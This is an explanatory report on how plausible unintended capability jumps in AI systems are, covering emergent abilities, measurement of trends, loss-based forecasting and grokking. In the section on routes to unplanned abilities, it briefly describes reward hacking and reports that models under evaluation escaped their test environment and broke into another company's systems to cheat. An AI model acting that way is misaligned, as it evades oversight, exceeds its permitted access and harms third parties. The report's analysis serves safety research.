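# How plausible are unintended capability jumps in advanced AI systems?

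## What counts as an unintended capability jump

An unintended capability jump is a sudden gain in what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do that its developers did not aim for. For example, a system that a company trains to write and repair computer code might become able to break into software at scale without anyone having intended it. This possibility has mattered in practice since April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) called that model's skill at attacking software a step-change over earlier models.

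*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, separates two skills needed to break into software. The first is finding a vulnerability, a flaw that someone could misuse, and the second is developing an exploit, a working method of using that flaw to make the software do something it should not. For example, a drinks machine might drop a free can if a customer presses the coin-return lever exactly as the first can falls. The fault in the mechanism is the vulnerability, and the timed routine that produces a free can every time is the exploit. Many people might notice that the machine sometimes misbehaves without ever working out the routine. A vulnerability that the manufacturer does not yet know about is called a zero-day, because the manufacturer has had zero days to fix it.

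### Three senses of "unexpected"

People call an ability unexpected when its developers did not aim for it, when nobody forecast it, or when nobody noticed it until later. Evidence for one of these is often not evidence for another.

Samuel Bowman, a language-model researcher, gives examples of each in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023). Many specific skills, he writes, appear as a by-product of spending more on training, without developers aiming for them. A laboratory that pays for a larger model is "buying a mystery box": it can be confident of getting valuable new abilities but can say little about which ones. On forecasting, he describes a competition from summer 2021 in which experienced forecasters, with access to experts and a cash incentive, predicted how well language models would do on two tasks over the next four years. Results one year later were already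 well above the consensus forecast for 2024. Better test scores are much of what developers work towards, so this progress was intended, but it came faster than the forecasters expected. An ability can also go unnoticed. OpenAI's GPT-3 model did better on hard problems when asked to write out its reasoning, but researchers discovered this only several months after the company had put the model into wide use.

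Late discovery of this kind is not surprising, because a language model accepts any text, and an ability can stay unknown until somebody types something that calls on it. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) concludes that a model's creators may be unaware of most of its abilities. Testing can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1* uses lying as an example. If a model lies in one test out of a hundred, it can lie, but a hundred honest answers prove only that it did not lie in those hundred situations.

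An ability can also be unintended even when the developer fully expects it. A drug company may know quite precisely how many patients a new pill will make drowsy, but the drowsiness is still a side effect. Similarly, if a developer trains a model to repair code and expects its hacking to improve as well, the improvement in hacking is still unintended.

Developers can also aim at a capability to different degrees. Training a model on hacking exercises is plainly aiming at hacking, but training it on general programming in the hope that its security work will also improve is harder to classify. Outsiders can seldom check which of these happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, notes that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop most of the leading models. Claims about intention therefore depend heavily on what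 the developer says, and they are usually the weakest part of the evidence.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A capability is what a system can do when it tries, given suitable prompts, tools and computing time, while a propensity is what it tends to do unprompted. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes a similar distinction. The two can vary independently. As CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out, a model may obediently help a malicious user do harm, or it may break rules while trying to be helpful but have no dangerous skill.

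In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran evaluations that are an example of capability testing. AISI explicitly directed a model to attack vulnerable networks and gave it the access to do so, and the model carried out attacks in several stages. The result is strong evidence about what the model can do, but the test did not measure whether it would attack a network without being told to.

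Capability and propensity are harder to separate in practice than to define. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) compared systems with similar capabilities and found that differences in their propensities led to predictable differences in their scores. A system might therefore do poorly on a hacking test because it tends to refuse or is too cautious. If the next version lacks that tendency, its score will rise sharply, and an observer who sees only the scores will report a capability jump that didn't happen.

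### How developers make and use a model

A language model is a network of artificial neurons with adjustable connections. The larger models of 2023 had hundreds of billions of these connections. In pretraining, the first and usually very expensive stage, developers run enormous amounts of text through the network. The network predicts the next word, and the training program adjusts the connections to make the correct word more probable next time. The average error in these predictions is the pretraining loss.

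In this procedure, developers choose the data, the size of the network and the amount of computing, but not the abilities the model will learn. They can predict the resulting loss very accurately. The model learns arithmetic, translation or programming to the extent that they help with prediction. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where seasonal averages are far easier to predict than any single day. A particular task is a tiny part of everything a model can write, so performance on it can change quickly while the overall error falls smoothly. This is why researchers are interested in emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones.

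After pretraining, developers train the model further for particular uses. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and the training program adjusts it towards what earns reward. The reward may come from people who rate the answers. For mathematics and code, developers can use automatic checks instead. For example, they can run the model's code against a set of tests and reward the model if the tests pass. These checks take few resources and can be repeated millions of times, but they reward any method that gets the tests to pass, including ones the designers never thought of.

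People increasingly use the finished model as an agent, which works in a loop, using tools such as a web browser or a command line and acting on the results. Software called scaffolding connects the model to its tools. Testers also set a token budget, a limit on how much text the model may read and write on a task (a token is a word or a piece of one). These settings strongly affect performance. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute allowed 2.5 million tokens per task in one set of hacking tasks. It allowed up to 100 million in its simulated network attacks and judged that performance would probably still improve with a larger budget.

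Even versions of a model that share a name can differ in ability. Developers save versions, called checkpoints, as they train a model. AISI tested a newer checkpoint of a model it had already reported on, and the newer checkpoint completed a simulated attack that no earlier model had completed.

### Measuring a jump

A capability jump is a gain well above the previous trend on the same measure. Measures differ in their units, so it helps to convert the excess into months of progress at the earlier rate.

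The measure best suited to this is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agents' success rate to the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

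Now suppose that the horizon doubles every 5 months and that the trend predicts 1 hour for the next model. The model manages 4 hours. Going from 1 hour to 2 is one doubling and from 2 to 4 is another, so the model is two doublings, or 10 months, ahead of trend. In general:

months ahead = doubling time in months × log₂(observed horizon ÷ predicted horizon)

With the numbers above, that is 5 × log₂(4 ÷ 1) = 5 × 2 = 10.

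The doubling time used in this calculation is hard to determine. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times for the 50% horizon, depending on the year from which the trend starts. Here is how much calendar time the same two doublings take under each.

| Trend starts in | Doubling time | Two doublings equal |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | about 13 months |
| 2023 | 131 days | about 9 months |
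| 2024 | 89 days | about 6 months |

The table understates the problem because a different starting year also changes the horizon that the trend predicts for the new model, and therefore the number of doublings. Forecasters face the same difficulty when they choose which trend to extend. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast that started from a longest measured horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The forecaster was unsure whether a faster, more recent trend had taken over, so predicted 24 hours, and soon concluded that this had been too low.

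Changing the tasks also changes the estimates. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. At the newer doubling time, that increase equals nearly three months of progress, though the model had not changed. The uncertainty about a single model can be larger still. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. The top of that range is more than four times the bottom, so the uncertainty about one real model is as large as the entire jump in the worked example.

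Hacking tasks show the same sensitivity. In November 2025 AISI estimated that its cyber time horizon doubled every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. A gain of two doublings would have counted as 16 months of progress under the first estimate and about 9.4 months under the second.

Other measures merge many benchmarks into one index, which tends to rise in a straight line, so the conversion to time uses points per year. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives an example from Anthropic's own index. Two successive models, announced two months apart, differed by roughly 8 points on an index that had been rising by 15.7 points a year. At that rate, the gain equals about six months of progress. The steeper slope that Anthropic fitted to the same data implies 8.6 months. The trend would have delivered two months of that progress anyway, so if the earlier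 model was on trend, the later one was between four and seven months ahead. Anthropic also found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 or 4.3, depending on the model at which it let the trend line bend.

Tests also run out of questions hard enough for the newest models. METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks, and without the token limit AISI could not calculate a horizon for the newest models because they succeeded too often. Near such a ceiling, evaluators can tell that a model has pulled ahead, but it is nearly impossible to tell how far. An estimate of how much time a model is ahead of trend is much more trustworthy when several measures and starting dates give similar results than when it rests on a single chart.

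### Three routes to an ability nobody planned

An ability can arise as a by-product of training for something else. For example, the skills needed for code repair and hacking overlap, because a programmer has to understand what triggers a flaw to fix it. Anthropic explained the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview in this way, calling them "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy" (quoted in *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities*, 2026).

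A system may also gain an unintended ability because it helps achieve some other goal. Suppose developers reward an agent for passing a test, and the answers sit in a badly protected file. The agent can then pass by breaking into the file. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way that the designers did not intend. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a similar case in which models under evaluation escaped their test environment and, as CSIS recounts, broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, for information that helped them cheat. In such cases, the system may have learned the skill in training because the skill earned reward, or it may have already had the skill and merely used it. The system's capabilities grow only in the first case, while the second concerns its propensities, or what it tends to do.

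The remaining route is the late release of a latent ability, one that a model already has but does not show until somebody prompts, trains or equips it differently. GPT-3's written-out reasoning is an example. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully displaying it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed published techniques such as better prompts, tool use and scaffolding. Most improved performance as much as using more than five times the original training computation would have, and some as much as using more than twenty times. Any additional training the techniques required typically cost less than 1% of what the model had cost to train. The review included no new experiments, and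 the techniques helped on different tasks, so their gains cannot simply be multiplied together. Still, a developer who tests a model once, with one set of tools, has measured only what it can do with those tools.

A single case can involve more than one route. A hacking skill might emerge as a by-product of training on code, lie latent until someone supplies a better scaffold, and then serve an agent as a way to pass a test. Four questions therefore help compare cases as different as a language model that learns to add and an agent that breaks into a company's servers: how large the gain was relative to the earlier trend, whether the developers aimed for it, whether anyone could have foreseen it from the evidence available beforehand, and by which route it came. We learn little about unintended jumps from a huge gain that a company trained for, or from an unplanned skill that grew at the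 expected pace for years.

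## Language models that gained abilities as they grew

### Arithmetic in GPT-3

The best-known early example of an ability nobody aimed for is arithmetic in GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in May 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) compared the full model, which had 175 billion parameters (adjustable connections in the network), with seven smaller versions, the smallest of which had 125 million. All eight were trained on 300 billion tokens of text, and only to predict the next token. Differences in their abilities therefore came almost entirely from size.

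The pretraining loss fell smoothly, by about 10% for each tenfold increase in training computation, roughly as the team expected from earlier research on smaller models. Arithmetic scores rose far less evenly. To test arithmetic, the researchers put 50 solved problems into the prompt as short questions and answers, followed by a new problem for the model to complete. This method, called few-shot prompting, doesn't change the network, and the examples only show the model what kind of answer to give.

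Here is how the two largest versions did on several kinds of problem, with 2,000 random examples of each. The 8% figure comes from Ganguli and colleagues, who plotted results for the same family of models.

| Problem | 13 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | about 50% | 100% |
| Three-digit addition | 8% | 80% |
| Four-digit addition | under 10% | about 25% |
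| Two-digit multiplication | under 10% | 29% |

On three-digit addition, versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1% of the time.

The largest model does not seem to have simply memorised more sums. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17 of them. The model's mistakes also looked like errors in calculation. For example, it often failed to carry a one.

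Arithmetic was a by-product ability in the sense of the previous section. Sums make up a tiny part of the text on the web, and training did not specially reward getting them right. But the researchers did suspect that larger models would be better at learning a task from examples in the prompt, and they built GPT-3 partly to find out. Across 42 benchmarks, average performance rose faster with model size when the prompt included examples than when it didn't. So the team expected broad improvement, and arithmetic was one of the areas where it happened to be dramatic. Some other tasks showed no improvement. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the full GPT-3 still scored 49.4%, where guessing gives 50%.

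The size of the arithmetic jump is hard to judge for two reasons. OpenAI trained no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, a thirteenfold gap, so the scores are compatible with a steady climb across that range. The jump is also hard to convert into months of progress, because the eight models belonged to one project and the trend tracks model size rather than time.

### The 2022 catalogue

Two years later there were enough large models to check whether arithmetic was an isolated case. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collected examples of emergent abilities, which it defined as abilities that only larger models have and that can't be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models' results. Scores on tasks that test these abilities stay near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then climb.

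"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" plots test scores mostly against training computation, measured in arithmetic operations. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until about 2 × 10²² operations, the amount used to train the 13-billion-parameter version. Google's LaMDA models stayed close to zero until about 10²³. Scores rose in a similar way on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25%. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 26% and the full-size model scored 43.9%.

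After GPT-3 failed at Word in Context, Brown and colleagues suggested that the problem might lie in the design of the model, which reads text in one direction only. This was a plausible explanation of why scaling would not help. About two years later, however, Google's PaLM scored above chance with much the same design, using 540 billion parameters and about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations of training.

Wei later kept a public list, *137 Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Sixty-seven of the entries were tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by many researchers, and 51 were subjects in the MMLU exam. A model that learns to handle multiple-choice questions may improve on dozens of exam subjects at once, so the list contains far fewer than 137 separate jumps in ability.

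The size at which an ability appears also depends on how people train and question the model. The 2022 paper lists eight-digit addition, which a network with 40 million parameters could do after extra training in writing out the intermediate steps. GPT-3, which is more than 4,000 times larger, got about 9% of five-digit sums right when it had to answer without writing out the steps.

Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues (2022), in *PaLM*, give a better indication of how common the jumps were. They trained models of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. For each of 150 BIG-Bench tasks, they drew a line through the two smaller models' scores and extended it to the largest model's size. The largest model beat the line by more than 10 percentage points on 25% of the tasks, and by more than 20 points on 15%. This is close to this report's definition of a capability jump, and it suggests that jumps on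 individual tasks were fairly common. However, a trend drawn through two points is unreliable. If both smaller models are guessing, the line is flat, and any later success counts as a jump.

### The objection that the scoring made the jumps

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) suspected that abilities seemed to appear suddenly because researchers had chosen scores that make steady improvement look like a leap.

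If a model gets each step of a 10-step task right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and receives credit only when every step is right, it succeeds with probability p¹⁰.

| Success on each step (p) | Success on the whole task (p¹⁰) |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

Over these four rows, the model's accuracy rises by 19 percentage points on a single step and by 79 on the whole task. Someone who saw only the right-hand column for two models of very different sizes would report that a new ability had appeared. Schaeffer and colleagues made the same argument in terms of loss. If the average loss on each token is ℓ, the model gives the right token a typical probability of e^(−ℓ), and gets n tokens in a row right with a probability of about e^(−nℓ). A smooth decline in ℓ can therefore produce a steep rise in the share of answers that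 are exactly right.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability came from the way answers were scored. It rescored the GPT-3 family's outputs on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, replacing exact accuracy with the number of tokens that had to be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct the answer. On that measure, performance improved smoothly with model size. The paper also kept the strict score but used many more test questions. The smaller models, which had seemed unable to do the problems, got a few right, more often than chance would predict. Their correct answers had been too rare for a short test to detect.

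Schaeffer and colleagues then looked across BIG-Bench and found emergent abilities under at most five of its 39 preferred metrics. Two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the cases that human annotators had identified. These were exact string match, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, and multiple-choice grade, which gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which measures how far the probabilities the model assigned are from the truth, the sudden gains disappeared.

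"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also describes producing jumps on purpose in image networks, which nobody had thought of as having emergent abilities. The researchers trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average reconstruction error fell gradually as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted only the images whose error was below a fixed threshold, larger networks seemed to suddenly gain the ability to reconstruct images. They got the same effect with networks that classify handwritten digits by giving credit only if a network classified every image in a group correctly.

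The image experiments prove that the choice of score alone can create an apparent jump, but not that every jump in a language model arose that way. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly allow that real ones may exist. The two camps also agreed more about the data than the word "mirage" implies. Wei and colleagues had already shown in an appendix that, on six tasks, the probability of the correct answer improved in models whose accuracy was still no better than guessing.

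### When partial credit is no use

For many tasks, people care about the strict score. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong character may not run. Anyone who wants to use the model, or worries about what others could do with it, needs to know how often the whole answer is right. Over the rows of the table above, that frequency rises from about one in nine to nine in ten, which is a real change for the user however the answers are scored.

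The formula can explain sudden jumps only up to a point. For a 10-step task to go from 10% success to 90%, success on each step must rise from about 79% to about 99%. The error rate on each step must then fall from about 21% to about 1%, a factor of about 20. If that happened between one model and the next, the improvement would be very large even when measured on single steps.

GPT-3's three-digit addition is a rough example. If each sum needs three digits and the model gets each digit right independently, then getting 8% of sums right corresponds to getting 43% of digits right, and 80% of sums corresponds to 93% of digits. Measured by digits, the tenfold increase is roughly a doubling, which looks much less surprising but is still a large gain.

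The objection mainly affects whether developers can foresee a new ability. A developer who measures success on each step can see the ability developing, while one who looks only at exact answers will see nothing until late. This matters because tests of dangerous abilities often measure only whether a model completed the task. However, the calculation assumes independent errors, and real errors can cluster. If a model always fails at one particular step, its success on the others is little help in predicting when it will complete the whole task. A model may also notice and correct its mistakes, which can raise its success rate above p¹⁰.

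### Attempts to predict abilities from smaller models

If the underlying improvement is smooth, developers should be able to forecast an ability before training the model that will have it. OpenAI tried this with GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted performance on part of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation, and recorded the forecast before training finished.

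The method depends on a change of scale similar to the one Schaeffer and colleagues used. OpenAI extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate across problems, rather than the raw pass rate. Taking the logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum, so log(p¹⁰) becomes 10 × log(p). The transformed score followed a simple curve. But the method only works when smaller models solve a problem at least occasionally, since the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

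The success of this forecast is less reassuring than it sounds, because an unexpected ability would show up in the problems that no small model can solve. OpenAI also gave an example where the trend in smaller models failed to predict GPT-4's performance. In the hindsight neglect test, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible when its outcome suggests the wrong answer. Scores had been getting worse as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend and did very well.

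Researchers can also compare models by their loss, or error in predicting text, instead of their size. A small model trained for a long time may reach the same loss as a larger one trained briefly. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of many sizes on the same mixture of text and found that models with equal loss did equally well on a range of tasks. On some tasks, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. But on MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

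The flat stretch remained when Du and colleagues switched to scores with partial credit. This is the best evidence from these years that the metric objection does not explain every case. A threshold of this kind is of limited use for forecasting, however. The figure of 2.2 applies only to that text, tokenization and network design, and nobody can read the threshold off the graph until some model has crossed it.

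*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to predict some abilities slightly before they emerge. The researchers took models that could not yet do a task and fine-tuned them, meaning they trained them further on examples of it. Fine-tuning makes the ability appear in weaker models than would otherwise have it, and with more examples it appears in weaker models still. By varying the number of examples and extrapolating down to almost none, the researchers estimated how capable a model would have to be to do the task with prompting alone. In some cases they could tell whether an ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computation. That is useful, but the largest GPT-3 model was trained with more than 13 times as much computation as the second-largest.

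Scores on multiple-choice exams are hard to predict for a further reason, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They followed how scores are calculated from raw probabilities, in five families of models and on 12 benchmarks. The probability of the right answer is quite predictable, but the score also depends on the probabilities of the few wrong answers offered. Suppose a larger model raises the right answer from 2% to 4% but raises a wrong one from 1% to 5%. It now gets the question wrong, even though it has become better at predicting the right answer. A forecaster would therefore have to predict the probability of every wrong option too.

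In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined existing data on how task scores change with loss and found a predictable relationship in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the setup, such as measuring loss on different text, could completely change the shape of the trend.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that luck can affect whether a model learns a skill. They trained the same small networks repeatedly, changing only the random numbers from which training starts. On some tasks the results fell into two clusters, success and failure, with few cases in between. The chance of success rose gradually as the networks grew. A developer who trains one model of each size would see only a failure followed by a success, not the gradual rise. If large models behave similarly, even a perfect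 forecast would give only the probability that the next model has an ability. Large models are far too expensive for anyone to train dozens of copies and check.

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues on more philosophical grounds that the disputes about metrics and loss thresholds miss how abilities arise. In his view, abilities belong to the network as a whole and come from the interaction of simple parts, much as complex behaviour does in physics or biology, so nobody can derive them from the parts. He points to a finding that changing a single starting weight by about one part in ten billion can alter a trained network as much as restarting from new random values. This sensitivity does not settle much about capability jumps, because two networks that differ in every weight can still have the same arithmetic score. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the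 repeated training runs by Zhao and colleagues are better evidence about it than the sensitivity of single weights. In small networks, researchers have traced some sudden gains to particular internal changes.

### How well pretraining loss tracks ability now

By 2026, how loss relates to ability had become a policy question. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures and proposed that AI developers use such figures in shared safety standards. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from training one general predictor of text, and that later techniques mainly harness what the predictor has learned. If so, measuring the predictor gives some information about abilities that nobody has thought to test. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports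 that a week later OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for laboratories to agree on such limits, with safeguards required before each step up.

OpenAI's measure is log-perplexity, another name for the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate", and it does the same for every token in the test text. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. Perplexity is e raised to that average.

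GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test text, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest released model at the time, had 0.761. This means the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 47% in about four years. The differences multiply across tokens, as they do in p¹⁰, so over a passage of 20 tokens of average difficulty, the newer model gives the correct text about 100 times the probability that the older one did. This is one reason why small changes in loss can accompany large changes in ability.

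In February 2026, pretraining loss across OpenAI's models began falling about seven times as fast as before. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, covers 13 OpenAI models, all measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026. An unreleased OpenAI model from November 2026 had a loss of 0.732, which was 0.029 lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's. That difference equals about 16 months of progress at the old rate, or a little over two months at the new one.

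That break could be partly a measurement problem. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's test sample is small and that the company changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. But that change came in 2024, well before the break. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the graph's shape might be an artefact, although the blog's author doubts it.

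The acceleration may also have a fairly mundane explanation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum post, argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved its problems, so the gains from two years of ordinary research arrived together. Brockman had described Spud, the internal name of one of the models from around March 2026, in much the same terms. If this is right, the acceleration was a delayed gain and may not continue. It would still have been a jump for anyone outside the company, who saw the flat trend but not the research that was accumulating.

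Pachocki links particular abilities to particular losses. According to overfeed.news's summary, OpenAI says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that further transformative abilities are likely between 0.68 and 0.70. If the unreleased model's loss kept falling at the rate METR measured for 2026, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four. This gives a rough date for new abilities but doesn't identify them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, made a related complaint, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scale. The mathematical breakthroughs were matched to a loss only after they happened, just as Du and colleagues could locate their threshold only in models that had already passed it.

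On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with his company's loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The most important for predicting jumps is that loss doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.

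OpenAI's models illustrate this. The figures below combine the losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as given in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article. The last column shows Epoch AI's own scores, from its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
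|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

o3 came out 11 months after GPT-4o with practically the same loss, but scored 22 points higher on Anthropic's index. That is about 17 months of progress at the rate of 15.7 points a year given earlier for that index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

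Anthropic's models show the same pattern. 机器之心 reports a loss of 0.279 for each of three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, while their index scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. The 0.279 is not comparable with OpenAI's 0.904 because the two companies measure loss on different text. Within each company, however, loss had nearly stopped changing from one model to the next while the models improved rapidly.

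Du and colleagues found that models with equal loss have equal abilities, but they compared only models that had been through pretraining alone. Equal loss no longer implies equal abilities after extensive reinforcement learning, which had become a large part of training by 2025.

Since early 2026, OpenAI's models have shown the opposite mismatch, with loss improving much faster than before but general capability indices showing no comparable acceleration. On 5 December, METR offered a hypothesis to explain this in a note that went through less review than its usual reports, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR suggests that the indices may depend partly on how well a model uses extra output tokens, for example to reason at length before answering, and models differ in this skill. Loss does not depend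 on it because loss measures one prediction at a time.

Kaplan also objects that if loss became a limit, a developer could easily make its loss look worse without making its products worse, for instance by altering the final stage of pretraining. Customers would not mind, because they never see the loss. A limit might also push companies towards smaller pretrained models with much heavier reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this is the riskier way to build AI, because a flaw in how the training gives rewards can teach a model to behave badly. It would also shift progress into the part of training that loss does not measure, so sudden gains might come with less warning than they do now.

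He proposes keeping loss as an early signal and adding other measures: an index of general capability after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These would have caught o3, but a company can use them only after it finishes training a model, whereas it can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins.

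## Small networks in which a sudden gain was traced

Some sudden gains in test scores come only from how researchers score the answers. To find out whether others involve a real change in the model, researchers have examined the inner workings of networks small enough to follow throughout training. In several of these networks, the gain was real, and internal changes had been under way for some time before the results improved.

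### Grokking

A network can memorise its training examples and only much later learn the rule behind them. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named this effect in *Grokking*. They trained small networks, with about 400,000 parameters, to fill in tables of arithmetic operations.

One of the tables was for division modulo 97, which uses only the numbers 0 to 96 and starts counting again at 0 after 96. Three divided by two is 50, because 2 × 50 = 100, which becomes 3 when 97 is subtracted. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it had to learn how the numbers relate from the equations alone.

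The researchers trained the network on half of the possible divisions and tested it on the other half. It got nearly all the training problems right before step 1,000. Its accuracy on the unseen problems improved very little until about step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only close to step 1,000,000. The gain came very late, but it may not have been quick, since up to 900,000 steps separate its first signs from near-perfect accuracy.

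Power and colleagues saw this long delay mainly when the training set was barely large enough. With more data, the scores on seen and unseen problems rose closer together. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking with images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. The researchers in all these experiments wanted the network to learn the task, so grokking is evidence about how suddenly an ability can appear, but not about whether one can appear without developers intending it.

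### How one network learned to add

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a network of this kind does internally in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer network to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

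The network had learned to add by rotation, much as one adds hours on a clock. Take a clock face numbered 0 to 11 and the sum 9 + 5. Each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, and 60° is 2 o'clock. A network has no hand to turn, so it does the same thing with sines and cosines:

1. It converts each number to the cosine and sine of its angle. For 9 these are 0 and −1, and for 5 they are −0.87 and 0.5.
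2. It combines them using two identities from school trigonometry. The cosine of the total angle is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the sine is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°.
3. It scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.
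4. It repeats the calculation with the numbers spaced differently around the circle and adds up the scores. If each unit is 150° instead of 30°, then 2 again scores 1, but 1 and 3 score −0.87. The totals are 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours and 1 for the closest competitors, 0 and 4.

The last step matters much more with 113 numbers, because a single spacing always gives some wrong answer a score of 0.998. The network used five main spacings, which Nanda and colleagues call key frequencies.

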